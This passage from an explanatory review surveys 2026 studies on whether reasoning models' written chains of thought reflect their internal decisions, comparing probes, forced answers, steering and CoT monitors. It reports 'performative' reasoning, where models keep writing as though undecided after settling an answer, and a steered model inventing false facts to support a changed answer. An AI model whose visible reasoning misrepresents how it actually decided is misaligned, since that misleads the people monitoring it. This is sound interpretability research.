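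On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final letter well from the beginning, while the monitor did so only after much more of the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing as though undecided after its states already reveal a confident answer.

To measure this, they compared how fast the accuracy of two readings rises over the course of the reasoning. If the probe's accuracy climbs steadily from 85% to 95% and the monitor's from 40% to 95%, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.55 and the gap is 0.45. If both climb from 35% to 85%, the gap is 0. The results were:

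| Model and test | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the hard questions, the gap almost disappears for R1 but falls by only about half for GPT-OSS. The conclusion that models reason genuinely on hard questions therefore fits R1 much better than GPT-OSS.

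These figures measure the difference between the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy, not the share of the reasoning that was performative. A probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor from start to finish would score 0, because the slopes would be equal. The figures also depend on the monitor's instructions, which were to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. This keeps its early accuracy low and leaves more room for it to rise.

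Individual cases are easier to interpret. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe assigned over 90% confidence to R1's final letter before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change. On a question about printing part of a list in Python 3, the probe reached 90% for option B, which would have been correct in Python 2. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer. A researcher who stopped the reasoning at step 30 would have recorded B with high confidence.

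On average, phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" were related to the probe's readings. In R1's MMLU answers, such changes of direction were less than half as frequent per step when the probe stayed above 90% throughout (0.020) as in the other answers (0.045). But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when a model wrote such a phrase and when the probe's reading changed.

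### Is a forced letter a decision or a guess?

A forced letter shows what the model would answer if it were stopped at that point. One letter would score highest even if the model had not yet reached an answer. The model may also reach its answer only in response to the inserted text, since it processes those words with all its layers and can attend back to the question. Boppana and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer gives the model a few extra passes through the network and inserts text it would not normally have written at that point.

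The probe results partly address this objection. The probe reads states from uninterrupted reasoning and could also identify R1's final letter early on MMLU, so the inserted prompt can't have created all of that information. Averaged over all positions, the best probe was right 88% of the time.

However, a linear probe given only one token's state reached just 32% accuracy, so most single states don't hold the answer in a form that such a probe can read. The attention probe draws on every earlier token, so it might combine clues that the model had not yet combined. Boppana and colleagues tried to rule this out by training the attention probe on random labels, which cut its accuracy to 28%. But that drop was bound to occur, because no probe trained on random labels could predict the answers to new questions.

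The two readings also differ in smaller models. Boppana and colleagues tested Qwen models that had learned to reason from R1's outputs. In the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became worse at predicting the final letter in the second half of the reasoning. If forced answers measured the model's decision cleanly, they should predict the final letter better as the model approaches its answer. The researchers suggest that the forced letter depends too heavily on whatever the model is working on at that moment, which yields a plausible answer instead of the model's real belief.

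The objection is therefore much weaker for R1 on easy questions, where an independent reading agrees with the forced letter, but it still applies to smaller models in the middle of a long chain. Any model can also match its final letter by chance. A model that guessed at random among four options at each of five cuts would match its final letter at least once 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). Researchers therefore need to find the point after which the letter stays the same, which may come well after the first match.

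Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for that point in three reasoning models. They made each model answer after every sentence of its reasoning, on mathematics problems, logic problems and GPQA-Diamond, and marked the sentence that raised its confidence most. In gpt-oss-20b, that rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer usually settled in a single step, much as it does on the invented Neptune question. Where this step fell depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

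Before that step, gpt-oss-20b often gave a different answer, with an average probability of 0.69, and later abandoned it. A high score partway through is therefore weak evidence of the model's final choice, even if the model isn't guessing. Scalena and colleagues left out every chain where the model was right without reasoning, as it would be on questions like the planet one, or where its confidence in the right answer rose by less than 0.5. The positions therefore describe only questions on which reasoning made a large difference.

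### Answers that are readable before the reasoning starts

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained a probe to predict the model's final answer from the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. They tested five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about a footballer is plausible. They randomized whether "yes" was option A or B, and converted each final letter to "yes" or "no" before training the probe, so it could not succeed by predicting a preference for one letter.

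They measured the probe by AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5. They also replaced the chain of thought with three dots on 50 questions that the model had originally answered correctly, and counted how often the answer changed. For Gemma 2 9B, the results were:

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by the dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
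| Spotting anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% | 2% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0% |
| Judging sports sentences | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% | 52% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% | 20% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. On sports, replacing the reasoning with dots changed 52% of the model's correct answers. This is weaker evidence that the model needed its reasoning than it looks, because the model was 77.8% accurate without any. The dots probably confused it, since the worked examples in the same prompt all contained full reasoning. The way researchers remove the reasoning can therefore affect the results as much as its absence does.

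Cox and colleagues then tested whether the models used the direction they had found. They built a steering vector from the average states before "yes" and "no" answers, and applied it at every token the model wrote. The steering vector changed more answers than random vectors of the same length at right angles to it, especially in the two largest models.

In one case, a steered model supported its new "yes" by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the model listed true facts and then gave an answer that contradicted them. Cox and colleagues take these contradictions as evidence that the direction can change the answer without acting through the written reasoning.

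That is possible, but the steering was still active when the model wrote its final answer, so it could have pushed the model towards "yes" only at that point. Cox and colleagues accept this and suggest switching the steering off before the answer phrase. The steering also often damaged the reasoning. In a random sample of 200 replies in which the answer changed, another model classified 108 as containing false statements and reaching a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

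The early signal may not be a decision either. Cox and colleagues think the direction represents general concepts such as "implausible" or "anachronistic". A model that represents an iPhone at Iwo Jima as anachronistic has almost all the information it needs to answer, but it may not have chosen an answer yet.

The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. In GPT-OSS 20B, Cox and colleagues could read the answer well in advance only on the anachronisms task, and steering had almost no effect on any task. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success with a decision that involves no letters, whether to call an external tool such as a search function. In Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a linear probe predicted that decision with an AUC above 0.9 before the reasoning began. About 5% of the way through the reasoning, the predictions became less accurate, but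 they were nearly perfect by the end. Steering at the highest strength tested reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the change. Models trained to reason can evidently have an early leaning that affects their decision, but this result is about a choice between two actions, and many exam questions require more working out.

### The final answer or the next one mentioned?

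A model that reasons about a multiple-choice question usually discusses several options. Just before it writes one of them, such as "Venus", its state must contain whatever it needs to produce that word. If Venus is also its final answer, a probe that detects only the upcoming word will seem to have detected the decision.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two by training two probes on the same states, one to predict the next candidate the model would mention and the other to predict its final answer. They used synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. The main test used the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and only if it had not yet named the right one. On the planet question, this would be the token before "Venus" in "It could be Venus", in a chain that ends with Mercury.

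| Model | Next mention | Expected by chance | Final answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

At these positions, the probes could predict the next mention almost perfectly but could barely predict the final answer. They could predict the final answer only when the model was about to write it. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe's accuracy rose from 18% at sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion to 86% at one token before.

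Insensitive probes don't fully explain this. When Han and colleagues added an artificial trace of the right answer to Qwen's states at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy rose to 32%. The probe could still have missed a fainter signal or one in a different form.

In an exploratory experiment, they also replaced the model's state before it mentioned one candidate with its state from before a mention of another. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they changed nothing. The information the probe read at those positions clearly affected which candidate the model mentioned next, but seemed to have very little effect on its final answer.

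On MMLU, Han and colleagues found the reverse. They ran Qwen3-8B in its usual reasoning mode and used a probe like that of Boppana and colleagues, which draws on all the earlier tokens. At positions where the next letter the model mentioned differed from its final answer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next mention beat its baseline by 23. Even before the model had mentioned any letter, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 40 points.

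Part of the difference arises because the next mention keeps changing during a chain and is harder to predict than the final answer, which stays the same. The two margins therefore don't measure how much information the states hold about each target.

In the same experiment, the probe usually followed the model's own answer rather than the correct one when the two differed. Qwen3-8B answered 102 of the questions wrongly, and on those the probe gave the model's letter 80% of the time and the correct letter 12% of the time. However, these averages include positions where the model had already stated its choice.

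Han and colleagues can't say why the two experiments disagree, because the model, the questions, the positions and the type of probe all differed. They tried to vary the model and the task separately, but the next-mention probes did not train reliably on the puzzles. The results may differ because, early in its reasoning on a puzzle, the model has no answer yet for a probe to detect. Llama scored no better than chance on the puzzles without reasoning, whereas a model can answer many MMLU questions from memory. This explanation would fit the difference between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond in R1.

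This confound applies more directly to probes than to forced answers, because a forced prompt is a request for the final answer, not the next option to discuss. But if the forced letter relies on the current text, as Boppana and colleagues suspect it does for the smaller models, discussing an option could still make the model more likely to give that option's letter.

### Did the model need the rest of its reasoning?

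When a forced letter settles early and stays the same, the model probably didn't need the remaining text to reach that answer. Results from Boppana and colleagues support this. Stopping R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

A model that can answer without a chain of thought can still be influenced by one. Cox and colleagues found that replacing the reasoning about anachronisms with dots changed only 2–14% of answers, depending on the model. Replacing it with reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer changed 52–78%.

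Scalena and colleagues damaged the reasoning on either side of the step where the answer settled, using difficult mathematics problems and gpt-oss-20b. They altered a share of the numbers in the text by up to 5 and then forced an answer. The original answer survived at these rates:

| Share of numbers altered | Altered up to the settling step | Altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
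| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly mattered more. Scalena and colleagues call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no influence on the answer, but heavy damage to it still changed 28% of answers. The comparison also somewhat favours their conclusion, because the model could still read its undamaged earlier working when they altered the later text, but had no undamaged copy in the other condition.

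Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found that the steps they singled out had less influence. They used the logit lens to track the probability of the right answer at each step, and picked steps where that probability hardly changed but disagreed with what the text had revealed so far. Replacing those steps with other text changed final accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Their broader estimate, that the internal reading and the text agree on 61.9% of steps, is harder to interpret because they counted the text as having reached the answer once the right answer appeared anywhere in it. A model that only listed the options could therefore count as having answered.

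Near the end of a chain of thought, the top-scoring letter depends mostly on the text of the chain. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave seven reasoning models one another's chains and measured the letter scores at eleven points. The questions were about how two sentences relate, and human readers had often disagreed on the answers. On one of the three datasets, the choice of chain explained 4% of the variation in accuracy halfway through the reasoning and over 99% at the end. By then, a model reading another model's chain usually gave the same letter as the model that wrote it, probably because the chain usually ended with its conclusion. The order of the other letters still depended mostly on which model was reading, so the scores below the top one may reveal little about the reasoning.

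A letter-score curve shows only when the letter became available, even if it rises at exactly the expected sentence. *Drop the Act* (2026), a paper on training models to stop padding their reasoning, separates this question of timing from whether the written premises imply the answer and whether the visible steps caused the model's internal computation. A proof's validity doesn't depend on whether it stops as soon as the answer is available or continues for pages afterward.

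On the Neptune question, C's score would have jumped the same way after the third sentence whether the model had used the division, matched the number 684 to an option, or made two errors that cancelled out. Researchers can narrow this down by changing a step and checking whether the letter changes too. Lanham and colleagues tried this on an algebra question where the model had to find 24% of 30% and correctly chose 7.2%. They changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20% and let it continue. The model worked out 6%, which wasn't among the options, and switched to 4.67%, even though 7.2% was slightly closer. Its letter therefore depended on the written number, but the experiment can't show how the model did the multiplication.
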